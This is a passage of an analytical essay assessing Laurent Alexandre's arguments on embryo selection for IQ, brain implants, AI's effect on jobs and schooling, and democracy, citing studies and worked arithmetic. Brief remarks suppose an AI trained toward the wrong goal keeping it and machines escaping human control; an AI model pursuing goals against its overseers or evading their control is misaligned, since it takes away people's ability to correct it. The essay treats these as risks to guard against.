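gain = *E*(*n*) × *s*

*E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. In other words, it is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos will be. For ten embryos it is 1.54. The other factor, *s*, is the spread of predicted IQ among the embryos:

*s* = 15 × √(*r*²/2)

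The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *r*² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score explains. The formula divides by two because about half of the genetic variation lies between families, so one couple's embryos show only the other half.

In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed a spread of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, for ten embryos. Under the formula, a spread of 7.5 requires a score that explains 50% of the differences in IQ. That is the whole genetic contribution on Alexandre's lower estimate, so a gain of 11.5 points would require a virtually perfect score. A score that explains 5% has a spread of 2.37 points and gives a gain of about 3.6.

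| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain if the score explains 50% | Gain if the score explains 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.7 |

Ehud Karavani and colleagues published a similarly low estimate in 2019, of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores of the time. They also compared children's genetic scores for height with their actual heights in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7, although DNA predicts height much better than it predicts intelligence.

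A gain of 3.6 points is an average, and parents who paid for it might never notice it, because siblings typically differ by more than ten points. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the selected child would outscore a sibling from a randomly chosen embryo only about 60% of the time. Even 3.6 is probably too high, since part of a genetic score's predictive power comes from the home. Parents who carry variants linked to long schooling also tend to own more books, but all their children grow up with those books, so this part of the predictive power doesn't help in choosing between embryos.

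American companies sell the service anyway. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to 50,000 dollars and advertising gains of more than six IQ points. With 100 embryos and a score that explains 5% of the differences in IQ, the formula gives a gain of 5.9 points, so the claim is roughly consistent with the science. But few couples have close to 100 embryos. To gain six points by choosing among ten, they would need a score that explains about 13.5% of the differences in IQ, and does so among siblings. In 2025 another company, Nucleus Genomics, began including IQ in a cheaper embryo report. In *Génétique*, an August 2026 article in Socialter, Edwyn Guérineau calls the promise of a made-to-measure baby a scientific swindle. That is fair if a clinic promises a brilliant child, but a small average gain is plausible.

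### The 60-point claim

Alexandre and Besnier debated enhancement in *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016). Alexandre credited Bostrom with the estimate that embryo selection could raise the IQ of a country's population by 60 points in a few decades, and added that gene editing could raise it further.

Even if embryos could be scored perfectly, a gain of 60 points would take more than five rounds of choosing the best of ten. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that is well over a century. Shulman and Bostrom gave a figure of less than 65 points for five such rounds, and discussed a laboratory method that could make them fast. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, so that several generations could pass without anyone growing up. Japanese researchers bred mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016, but the human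 version remained experimental. Alexandre's sentence doesn't mention the need for this method, and makes the 60 points sound like a result of sequencing embryos in a clinic.

He also talks about a whole population. About 4% of French babies come from assisted reproduction of any kind. If all their parents chose among ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 5% of the variation in IQ, the average IQ of a year's babies would rise by about 0.15 points.

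### Editing, and French law

If parents could edit an embryo's DNA, they would no longer be limited to the genetic combinations they happened to produce. Alexandre cites a Chinese experiment on 86 embryos, which he dates to April 2016, although it was published a year earlier. Seventy-one embryos survived, and the team tested 54 of them. Only a few of those tested carried the intended repair.

In the 2019 article, Alexandre discusses CCR5, the gene that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had tried to disable in twin girls to protect them against HIV. Researchers had found that CCR5 affects the brain, and Alexandre concludes that such changes will undoubtedly make it possible to raise children's IQ. The evidence came mainly from mice and from patients recovering after a stroke. No single gene is known to have a comparable effect in healthy people. Of the 74 variants that the large study linked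 to years of education, the strongest was associated with about nine extra weeks of schooling per copy. Even a modest effect would require editing dozens of variants. Many of the known variants are only markers that lie near the DNA responsible for the effect, so editing them might do nothing.

France forbids nearly all of this. The Civil Code bans eugenic practices that aim to organise the selection of persons, and the Criminal Code punishes them with up to thirty years in prison. Couples may have embryos tested only if they risk passing on a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease. The bioethics law of August 2021 opened IVF to single women and female couples and gave scientists more freedom to edit embryos for research, but nobody may transfer an edited embryo to a womb. The same law lets the government ban devices that alter brain activity if they seriously endanger health,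 or if it has good reason to suspect that they do.

Alexandre thinks such bans will give way because society has already accepted selection. He told Besnier that 97% of fetuses with Down's syndrome are aborted, a figure that can only be right for diagnosed cases. If the state allows and encourages this, he asked, how will it stop parents from preferring "fine, rather gifted children"? In an interview with Gènéthique, a bioethics news site, he said that a woman in early pregnancy could already abort because the child did not have blue eyes. He told Besnier he regretted that the return of eugenics had gone unnoticed.

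His prediction about parents may well come true, at least for couples who travel abroad. But women who end a pregnancy after a diagnosis have usually just learned that their child will be disabled. Very few people would go through hormone injections, egg collection and the risk of a failed transfer for 3.6 points.

### Implants

The neurologist Hervé Chneiweiss told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale that neurotechnologies read, or decode, brain activity and may also write information into the brain. An implant is invasive because a surgeon has to open the skull to place it.

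Implants have made progress in reading brain signals. In January 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the shoulders down. He learned to move a cursor by thought at about 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. By September 2025 twelve people had received the device. Other teams have converted attempted speech into text for people who can no longer talk.

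These patients regained the ability to do something that most people do with their hands or mouths. Alexandre's programme needs implants that can write something as complicated as knowledge into the brain. Doctors can already calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses deep in the brain, but nobody knows how a brain stores the rules of contract law, so engineers don't know what signal would add them.

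A healthy person also already has a fast connection to AI through their eyes, ears and phone. An implant might save the time it takes to type a question, but it wouldn't speed up the slow part, which is understanding the answer.

### Would enhanced people keep up?

Alexandre argues that we must enhance ourselves because AI will surpass us. If a couple select an embryo in December 2026, the child will be born in the autumn of 2027 and graduate in about 2050. If AI overtakes people in 2027, as he predicts, the child will start work more than twenty years later. The faster machines improve, the less embryo selection helps people compete with them.

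The gain also comes only once per generation, while the machines keep improving. At the 3 points a month that Alexandre claimed for ChatGPT, a model would make up 3.6 points in about five weeks and 11.5 points in less than four months. His rate means little as a measurement, but a model improving at any steady rate would eventually make up the same gain.

Making humans cleverer also does not make an AI obey. If developers have trained a system to pursue the wrong goal, it will still have that goal when its users' IQ rises by ten points. They might notice the fault sooner, unless the AI has also become cleverer by then. Implants could make matters worse, because whoever controls the software gains access to the brain. In Picard's summary of the 2017 book, Alexandre himself warns that freedom of thought, memories and convictions will become open to manipulation.

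Alexandre could make a better argument based on rare talent. A small shift in average IQ has a large effect at the top of the bell curve. If a whole generation gained 3.6 points, the share of people above 145 would more than double, from about 0.13% to 0.29%. A gain of 11.5 points would multiply it by more than nine. Some of those people might find new ways to control AI. This is a serious reason to want enhancement, but only if we still have several decades to use it.

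Some of Alexandre's other advice suits his forecast better. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, an interview about his book on the 2027 presidential election, he suggests forbidding AI to improve itself without control or to make decisions without human authorisation. These limits address the danger directly, and legislators can vote for them without cognitive enhancement. Adults can also start now on the self-teaching he recommended to de Pape.

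### The race between countries

Alexandre usually replies that other countries will enhance their children whatever the French decide. In the debate with Besnier he cited a survey in which 13% of the French approved of raising children's IQ by acting on the fetus, compared with 38% of Indians, 39% of Chinese and 50% of young Chinese. He argued that countries that agreed on enhancement could gain a considerable geopolitical advantage, and that "eugenicist countries would quickly become the masters". In Revue Politique et Parlementaire he asks what would become of Europe's babies if China and the United States mass-produced gifted ones.

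The argument describes an arms race, in which each country might prefer a world without enhancement but none wants to be the only one that abstains. Unlike the comparison with machines, this argument only requires people to stay ahead of other people, not to reach the level of AI.

Alexandre justifies enhancement by citing both superior machines and the race between countries, but the first argument largely undermines the second. If AI surpasses everybody, a country's strength will depend much more on its machines and who controls them than on whether its engineers have an average IQ of 100 or 104. The race is therefore a good reason for enhancement only if AI does not overtake humans soon.

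The race has also not gone as he expected. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since 2021. The companies that sell IQ screening are mostly American, and they sell it to individual couples, without any national programme. Alexandre now also says that 38% of Americans wish to raise their babies' IQ. The figure probably comes from a 2023 survey in *Science*, in which respondents imagined that they were already having IVF and could have the embryos screened free of charge to improve a child's chances of attending a top college. Agreeing to screening under those conditions does not show that someone would start IVF to get it.

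The biologist Jacques Testart, who helped create France's first IVF baby in 1982, rejects the biotechnology race. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) summarises his debate with Alexandre in the weekly *La Vie*. When Alexandre warned against being left behind by countries that invest heavily in biotechnology, Testart answered that falling behind in a race towards the edge could be an advantage for survival. He wanted the United Nations to organise citizens' conventions that would set legally binding limits on such technologies.

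Alexandre thought short-term thinking by governments would make any such plan difficult. He said governments like France's think fifteen days ahead, while China's thinks fifty years ahead and the technology giants a thousand. He exaggerates, but a treaty does need governments to keep to it after the next election. It would also have to cover private clinics, which are much easier to hide than missile silos. But selection takes so long to have an effect that a country that caught another cheating would have years to respond.

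### Besnier, Testart and Rey

The philosopher Besnier accepts artificial retinas and agrees with Rousseau that humans can perfect themselves, but he rejects the idea that technology should determine what counts as better. He quotes the physicist Dennis Gabor's maxim that whatever is technically feasible should be done, whatever the ethical consequences, and complains that worshippers of the market treat it as law.

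Besnier considers "improving the species" an old project with a compromised name, eugenics, and says Alexandre's "fetishisation of IQ" belongs to another age. He cites the myth in Plato's *Protagoras*, in which Prometheus gave humans fire and technical skill, but they would have destroyed one another if Zeus had not also sent them the art of politics. Besnier understands this art as the language in which people argue and decide together. Improving a population's skill at puzzles would not necessarily improve its ability to do this.

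Alexandre answered that enhancement would come through medicine, one patient at a time. He asked whether anyone in 2080 would imprison a blind person for accepting an artificial retina that gives better sight than a normal eye. He added that a vaccinated person is already enhanced. This is his best point in the exchange, because doctors cannot draw a sharp line between repair and improvement. But a law can still treat clear cases differently, such as an eye implant for a blind patient and IVF undertaken only to raise IQ.

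In *Laurent Alexandre et Jean-Michel Besnier. Les robots font-ils l'amour ?*, a review of Alexandre and Besnier's book, Lejeune (2017) replies that vaccination is prevention, neither cure nor enhancement. He also points out that Alexandre avoids the opening chapter's question of whether humans should be enhanced by answering that they will be, and already are. Lejeune considers this an argument from probability in the tone of an argument from authority. He finds Besnier much more convincing as a philosopher, but criticises both men for neglecting the climate emergency.

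Besnier also thinks transhumanism appeals to fear more than to hope. In Lejeune's account, he expects it to produce a "generalised hypochondria", in which people treat every limit of the body as an illness and fear being overtaken. Even without state coercion, parents who all wanted the same advantages could end up pressuring their children to be alike. This is hard to test, but Alexandre does put pressure on parents, telling them in Revue Politique et Parlementaire that strengthening their children's brains will be their only hope of securing the children's future.

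Alexandre distinguishes "positive" eugenics from the "negative" kind, which rejects embryos with a disease. Testart replied that embryo selection does both at once. His main objection is that IVF provides many embryos outside the body, which makes selection "incomparably more eugenic than abortion". The arithmetic supports this comparison, because selection produces an expected gain only when there are several embryos to choose from, and a couple deciding about one pregnancy has *n* = 1, for which the expected gain is zero.

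In the same debate, Testart called transhumanism an infantile ideology that revives old myths of the super-intelligent, immortal and invincible human. He thought most of its promises were empty but would still affect society. He complained that transhumanists put *Homo sapiens* on the workbench and forget that people are nothing without nature and a community.

Olivier Rey, a mathematician turned philosopher, developed a related idea in *Leurre et malheur du transhumanisme* (2018; roughly, "the lure and the misfortune of transhumanism"). He considers many of the promised enhancements fanciful but thinks the promises still do harm. They keep people attached to a form of technical progress that makes them more dependent and damages the world they live in, because people expect the next device to make up for it. In his view, the "enhanced" human is often diminished, able to do less and less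 without machines.

Rey's argument is strongest where Alexandre presents enhancement as an obligation. People who need a brain implant to keep their jobs have adapted to the economy, and it would be strange to call that an increase in their powers. But the argument doesn't apply to every device, since someone who regains the ability to write through an implant can do more than before, even though they depend on a machine.

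Alexandre treats many humanist objections as a cover for self-interest. In his op-ed he answers two critics, Édouard Tétreau of *Le Figaro* and Laetitia Strauch-Bonart of *Le Point*, who had argued that there is more to our humanity than cognitive ability. He calls them "neuro-conservatives" and accuses intellectual elites of "class selfishness", saying they panic at the thought of losing their superiority. Some critics may feel this way, but their motives have no bearing on how much embryo selection can raise intelligence.

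### Equality and the French transhumanists

Alexandre answers the elites by promising equality. He expects enhancement to close the gaps in intelligence that schools have failed to close, and writes that reducing inequality in this century will no longer depend on taxation. In the 2019 article, he wants to enhance the least gifted first.

Embryo selection is badly suited to narrowing differences in IQ. If every couple in France chose the best of ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ, the average would rise by 3.6 points, but the standard deviation would fall only from 15 to 14.9, because everyone would move up together. Even a perfect score would reduce it only to 13.7. To narrow the gap, the state would have to give disadvantaged families a much better service than everyone else, and even 100 embryos instead of ten would gain them only about 2.3 extra points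 with the 5% score. If only rich families paid for selection, the gap would widen.

France's transhumanist association, AFT-Technoprog, has a different main goal, which is to extend healthy life radically. According to Live Forever Club's *AFT*, a short profile, it pursues this while protecting the environment, paying careful attention to health risks and serving social justice. Its president, Marc Roux, taught history before he co-founded it. IRCAM's *Marc Roux* describes the association as progressive and lists his 2016 book *Technoprog*, on transhumanism in the service of social progress.

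A 2016–17 talk published by EPUdF Auteuil (2023), a Protestant parish in Paris, argues that French-speaking critics discovered transhumanism too late. By the end of the 1990s, many of its activists and thinkers had begun moving towards less radical and more progressive positions, and in 1998 they founded the World Transhumanist Association. These critics went on attacking the more extreme early movement.

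Alexandre and the association both want everyone to have access to enhancement, but for different reasons. Alexandre thinks people will otherwise lose to machines and to other countries, and he hopes universal enhancement will largely replace redistribution. The association supports equal access as part of a wider commitment to social justice, and it considers longer, healthier lives worth having whether or not AI ever surpasses humans.

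French public health insurance offers a practical model for wider access to enhancement. It already pays for up to four IVF attempts, which removes much of the difference between rich and poor patients. Covering a treatment against ageing in the same way would be expensive, but the approach would be familiar. To cover IQ screening, parliament would first have to legalise the test and then justify spending public money on a gain of 3.6 IQ points.

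## "Gods" and "useless people": work, school and democracy

Alexandre wants to equalise intelligence because he fears a society divided between people who master AI and people whom nobody needs. He took this idea from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari described a possible "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed, because algorithms could do any work they could offer. Meanwhile, a small elite might upgrade their bodies and brains to become the godlike humans of the book's title. Harari asked readers to treat his scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies.

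In his 2023 article for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre shortens this to "gods and useless", in English, and attributes the phrase to Harari. The gods are the masters of AI, and the useless are people who do not understand the new knowledge economy. He calls the vision a political nightmare and the phrase atrocious, and writes that we must do everything to prevent an "aristocracy of intelligence".

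He is much less hopeful about prevention, since he thinks no teaching method can significantly narrow intellectual gaps. He also rejects a universal basic income, which he describes as a way to park workers overtaken by ChatGPT, from the day they leave school until they enter Orpea, a chain of nursing homes. He writes that brain development should be universal instead, and he offers the elites a selfish reason to pay for it. He argues that the bourgeoisie imposed vaccination and hygiene because the microbes of the poor threatened them, and that the elites of 2050 will fear that less gifted people might destroy the social order.

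Alexandre condemns the division between "gods" and "useless people" but accepts its premise that mental ability decides who is useful. He assumes that IQ largely decides people's chances in life. From there he argues that AI makes the most able people more productive and replaces the rest, that income and influence go to those who remain useful, and that democracy cannot withstand the resulting gap.

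### Superstar pay

In the winter of 2018–19, Bloëdt asked Alexandre whether the digital revolution would widen inequality (*La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, 2018). Alexandre replied that an excellent furniture mover earns twice as much as a bad one, but an excellent AI specialist can win Facebook a hundred million users, worth tens of billions of dollars.

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained the mechanism in a 1981 paper on superstars. Suppose a programmer makes an app slightly better, by an amount worth ten cents a year to each user. With 100 million users, the improvement is worth 10 million euros a year. A mover who makes each job better by the same ten cents, for 200 households a year, adds 20 euros. Small differences in talent can therefore produce enormous differences in pay when one person's work reaches a whole market.

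Alexandre told Bloëdt that a good AI engineer could earn several million dollars a month. That figure is far too high for a good engineer, though perhaps not for the few most sought after. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars.

He also said that income inequality is much greater in this century than in the last. For France, this depends on the starting point. In the economist Thomas Piketty's long-run data, the richest 1% received roughly a tenth of all income in the 2010s. That was up from around 8% in the early 1980s but far below the share of about a fifth before the First World War, when inherited property mattered much more than technical skill.

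### Who gains from working with AI

High pay for a few specialists does not show that AI makes everyone else less useful. Alexandre told Bloëdt that no technology could raise people's cognitive abilities, especially those of the least gifted. That may be true of the abilities themselves, but in several experiments since then, AI raised the output of weaker workers most.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. It did this in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not yet have it. Agents with access resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained very little. The assistant was trained on past conversations,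 including those of the best agents, so its suggestions passed some of their technique on to beginners.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave short writing tasks to 453 graduates in professional jobs and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their texts 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak writers shrank. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that those who had started below average improved by 43% with AI, compared with 17% for those above. But when the researchers chose a task that the AI of the time did badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

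Judging an AI's advice takes skill, which can reverse the pattern. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners asked about harder problems, where general advice was little use. A support agent gets a suggestion for the conversation on the screen, whereas a business owner has to decide what to ask and which suggestions to ignore. Alexandre's first step fits the business owner's kind of work better.

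The experiments also cannot show how many of these jobs a company will keep, because they compared people who already had them. An AI assistant that helps a beginner answer customers as well as a veteran does already has much of the ability needed to answer them alone.

### Jobs for beginners

Employment figures give Alexandre more support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers in the same firm whose occupations were more or less exposed to AI, so that shocks to the whole firm would not distort the results. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age, it was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the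 same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work, not in those where they mostly use it as an aid.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result using a different method. They followed 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised jobs for people to integrate it. Six quarters after adoption, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 8% relative to firms that had not adopted it, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mostly from firms not hiring juniors, rather than from dismissals.

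Other causes could explain part of this. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. The comparison within firms accounts for some of these effects but not all, since a company short of money may keep its experienced programmers and stop hiring new ones.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The data ended in 2024. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers. Young people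 were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

All of this evidence lags behind the technology. At a parliamentary hearing with Babeau in April 2026, Alexandre argued that AI already surpassed experts at some cognitive tasks, above all coding, according to the anonymous website Mind Map IA. The support agents of 2023 had a program that suggested sentences. A company that can now hand a whole programming task to AI has much less reason to hire a beginner to learn by doing it.

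The American figures support Alexandre's fear of replacement but fit badly with his idea of who would be replaced. The furniture mover has so far lost no work to ChatGPT. Young developers are more exposed, even though they chose the field he described to Bloëdt as the route to extraordinary pay and many of them are presumably very good at IQ-test puzzles. Their older colleagues are safer because they have experience, which a test of reasoning does not measure.

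### Comparative advantage, and where it fails

Economists often answer fears of a useless class with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo published in 1817. It shows why people can find work even beside someone who is better at everything. Suppose a small firm employs Inès and Paul, who can each draft contracts or process invoices:

| | Contracts per day | Invoices per day | Invoices given up for one contract |
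|---|---|---|---|
| Inès | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Paul | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Inès is better at both tasks. If she and Paul each split the day evenly between contracts and invoices, they produce 2.5 contracts and 6 invoices. If Paul does only invoices, he finishes 4, and Inès needs a quarter of her day for the other 2. She spends the rest on contracts and drafts 3. The firm gets the same number of invoices and half a contract more. Paul is worth employing because his work on invoices frees Inès to draft more contracts.

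Suppose a machine that works at Inès's speed replaces her, and customers pay 200 euros for a contract and 60 for an invoice. With only one machine, the firm can earn 800 euros a day from contracts or 480 from invoices, so it keeps the machine on contracts and leaves the invoices to Paul, who brings in 240 euros a day.

The argument fails when firms can run as many copies as they like. Suppose each copy costs 40 euros a day. A firm that needs an invoice processed can start another copy instead of taking one off a contract. An invoice then costs 5 euros to produce and a contract 10, and competition pushes prices down to those levels. Paul still has a comparative advantage in invoices, which would earn him 20 euros a day against 10 for contracts. Comparative advantage guarantees that he has something to sell, but if food and rent cost him 50 euros a day, he cannot live on what he earns.

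Horses went through this in the United States, which had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull loads, but a tractor did it for less than the cost of their hay.

How close people are to this point depends on costs. Chips and electricity are still scarce enough that companies ration their best models. A machine that drafts contracts cannot lift a patient out of bed, and some customers will pay extra for a human. Cheap machines would also lower the price of many things Paul buys, though probably not the land under his flat. Alexandre expects these obstacles to disappear. In the 2023 article he predicts almost free AI and a collapse in the price of robots as Tesla, OpenAI and Google enter the market.

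If he is right, his "gods" are in trouble as well. At 10 euros a contract, Inès would earn 40 euros a day, which is also less than the cost of living, even though she is four times as able as Paul at contracts. The important division would be between people who own machines and people who live by their work, however clever they are. An elite of intelligence can last only as long as clever people are needed to work alongside machines, and by Alexandre's own forecast that period will be short.

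### The yellow vests and democracy

On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across France to protest against the government's plan to raise the tax on diesel by 6.5 cents a litre in January. The protests soon grew into a wider revolt over living costs and how President Macron governed.

Alexandre linked the yellow vests to the knowledge economy almost as soon as the protests began. By 9 December, Fillias (2018) had credited him in *Gilets jaunes* with the idea that AI would "manufacture" yellow vests. In the 2023 article, Alexandre blames schools, which he thinks steer children towards the jobs AI threatens most, and he expects many more yellow vests in France as a result. He treats the movement as a preview of how people will react when the economy no longer needs them. Fillias accepted the forecast but favoured a basic income, a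 remedy Alexandre rejects.

Researchers questioned 166 protesters and published the results in *Le Monde* that December. About a third were clerical and service workers, 14% were manual workers and about a quarter were not in work. Only about 5% were managers and professionals. These are roughly the people one would expect if Alexandre were right, though 166 people at roundabouts are not a representative sample of the country. But most of the protesters had jobs, and no AI of 2018 could have done the work of a care assistant or a lorry driver. Low pay also does not show low ability, since a care assistant earns little partly because public budgets set her pay.

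The sociologist Pierre Merle (2019) offers a simpler explanation in *Sentiment d’injustice et révolte sociale*. He asks why the revolt broke out at the end of 2018, and points to unfair taxation and an ill-suited ecological policy. The government had abolished most of the wealth tax in January 2018, before asking people who depend on their cars to pay more for fuel. Differences in cognitive ability cannot explain the timing, because they had not changed between the spring and the autumn.

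Merle does not refute Alexandre's longer story, because slow causes and sudden triggers can work together. Well-paid jobs had been concentrating in large cities for decades, which is one reason so many people outside them needed to drive. But the protesters asked for money and a say in decisions, which governments know how to provide. In December the government cancelled the fuel tax and announced about 10 billion euros of measures for people on low incomes. The interior ministry counted 66,000 protesters on 15 December, although winter and heavy policing also kept people at home. Alexandre had complained to Bloëdt that the welfare state can redistribute money but not IQ points, but much of what the yellow vests lacked was money.

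His next forecast of unrest, in 2023, was more specific. He predicted a social crisis as soon as ChatGPT-5 spread. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A month later French protesters tried to block the country under the slogan "Bloquons tout", but they were angry about the government's austerity budget.

Some evidence supports the step from income to influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policies in the United States and found that, after accounting for the preferences of the rich and of organised interests, those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Later researchers pointed out that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of these policies. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often, in 53% of cases. Both results concern money, so they do not show that clever people without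 money have much influence. Alexandre also worries that AI-made documents and videos will distort political debate, which could harm a democracy of equally intelligent voters just as much.

If only a small group remained useful, the rest would still be a large majority of voters, who could tax the machines and share out the proceeds. Harari gives a better reason to doubt that they would keep this power. He argues that modern states needed millions of workers and soldiers, which gave rulers a strong reason to grant ordinary people rights, schools and health care. If nobody needed their work, they could no longer put pressure on rulers by going on strike.

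Oil states give an idea of what could happen. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes and work, and the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that such governments tend to be less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. It put much of the revenue into a public fund that now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The danger to democracy is therefore real, but it depends on who owns the source of wealth and how strong the institutions are when it arrives, and raising everybody's IQ would not settle either.

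### School, from 1750 to "Stop Studying"

Alexandre called school obsolete in 2017, and in the 2023 article he compares it with the medicine of 1750. He told Bloëdt that opening the universities and giving everyone the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam, had widened access without making intelligence more equal.

Alexandre overstates how badly French schools do. He told Bloëdt that one child in three leaves school unable to summarise a five-line text. In the international PISA tests of 2018, about 21% of French 15-year-olds fell below the basic level in reading, which is still a lot of children. His proposal at the time for more research into teaching was reasonable. He estimated that the world had spent 100 billion dollars on breast cancer research since 1960, and thought it had spent very little on research into teaching. The case for far more trials of teaching methods doesn't depend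 on his views on genes.

*Ne faites plus d'études* (2025) gives up on reforming the university. The title means "stop studying", and the subtitle is "learning differently in the age of AI". Alexandre and Babeau would replace long university courses with self-teaching, very short courses and AI. Alexandre told de Pape that universities send young people to the slaughter because their courses no longer match the technology. He said that if he were 18, he would immediately found a start-up.

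He also told de Pape that universities had admitted young people who were not clever enough or not brave enough, and that today's world is not made for slackers. This is a change from 2018, when he emphasised genes. If hard work can keep someone competitive with AI, much depends on habits schools can teach.

Founding a start-up is poor general advice. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2020) studied 2.7 million American founders and found that those behind the fastest-growing companies were on average 45 when they started. AI may have made it easier for a teenager to build a product, but most founders of any age still fail, and someone without savings or a degree has little to fall back on. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor or a lawyer also needs a degree by law.

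Teachers have replied that the book's authors underrate what their own schooling gave them. Olivier Sarfati teaches in a *classe préparatoire*, an intensive course that prepares students for the entrance exams of France's most selective schools. In a debate on the book, he argued that these classes develop exactly the skills people need today, according to an automatic summary, Video Highlight's *L'IA rend la prépa et les écoles inutiles*.

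*(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative*, an essay on the website of a Swiss secondary school, responds to Alexandre's remark on the radio station Europe 1 in October 2025 that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. The essay argues that he can say so only because he was educated without it. He can check the chatbot's answers against what he already knows and reject the bad ones, which a child who has learned everything from the chatbot cannot do.

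The essay relies on an MIT study of 54 adults who wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. Of the ChatGPT users, 83% could not accurately recall what they had written a few minutes earlier, compared with about 10% of those who had no help. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only 18 people took part in the last session, when the groups swapped tools, and because someone who pastes in a paragraph has no reason to remember it.

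Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested learning more directly, with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly, but when they then took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. A second version gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. Pupils who used it did even better in practice and scored almost as well in the exam as those who had never had a chatbot. This result and the good results of the Nigerian trial, in which teachers guided the sessions, suggest that AI can help beginners learn if somebody who knows the subject has arranged how they use it, but they are much less encouraging for an 18-year-old using a chatbot alone.

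Fack and Huillery wrote *Enseignement supérieur* (2021), a note for the council that advises the French prime minister on economics, before ChatGPT was released. They found that people with a bachelor's degree earned 30% more than people who had stopped at a general or technological *baccalauréat*, and people with a master's degree earned 50% more. Both gaps had stayed fairly stable since the 1990s, although the number of graduates had risen greatly. Alexandre could object that graduates were already more able and would have earned more anyway, and this probably explains some of the difference.

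AI would have to reduce these gaps greatly before his advice paid off for the average student. Someone who works from 18 to 61 has 43 years of pay. Spending five years on a master's degree leaves 38. The degree breaks even if it raises pay by 5/38, or about 13%, ignoring student jobs, the advantage of having money earlier, and fees, which are low at French public universities. So three-quarters of the 50% advantage would have to disappear. This could happen if companies stop hiring beginners for graduate jobs, but someone who left school at 18 is also a beginner and has to persuade the same companies to hire them without a diploma.

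When Bloëdt suggested that workers could change occupations, Alexandre answered that this was pleasant for members of the elite, who enjoy books and training. People of more modest ability, he said, would panic at having to relearn everything every seven years.

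## What danger Alexandre warns of, and when he expects it

Alexandre describes the danger of mass uselessness most vividly, but he also fears that France and Europe will decline, that rival blocs will use AI for war and manipulation, and that machines may escape human control. Between 2017 and 2026, he changed how much weight he gave each danger and came to expect them much sooner.

### Decline, war and loss of control

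The 2017 book was mainly about schools. It presented loss of control as a rather cinematic threat, with the conscious, free-willed AI and the Neanderthals that Picard noted in his review.

Page counts give a rough idea of Alexandre's priorities in 2023. In *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024), the Brazilian translation of that year's version of his book, the parts on IQ, jobs, schools and enhancement fill 106 pages. A chapter entitled "The Third World War has already begun" fills 20. Alexandre spends 21 pages on whether AI endangers humanity's survival and whether the world will unite to face it, while three chapters against ecologists and prophets of collapse fill about 40. Near the start, he also spends only a few pages on whether humans will be intelligent enough to control ChatGPT.

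The war he describes is partly psychological. According to one heading, GPT-4 will create "cognitive bombs", and he expects each bloc to use AI to manipulate its adversaries and build cyberweapons. He accepts that regulating such a force would take international cooperation, but points out that the world is at war.

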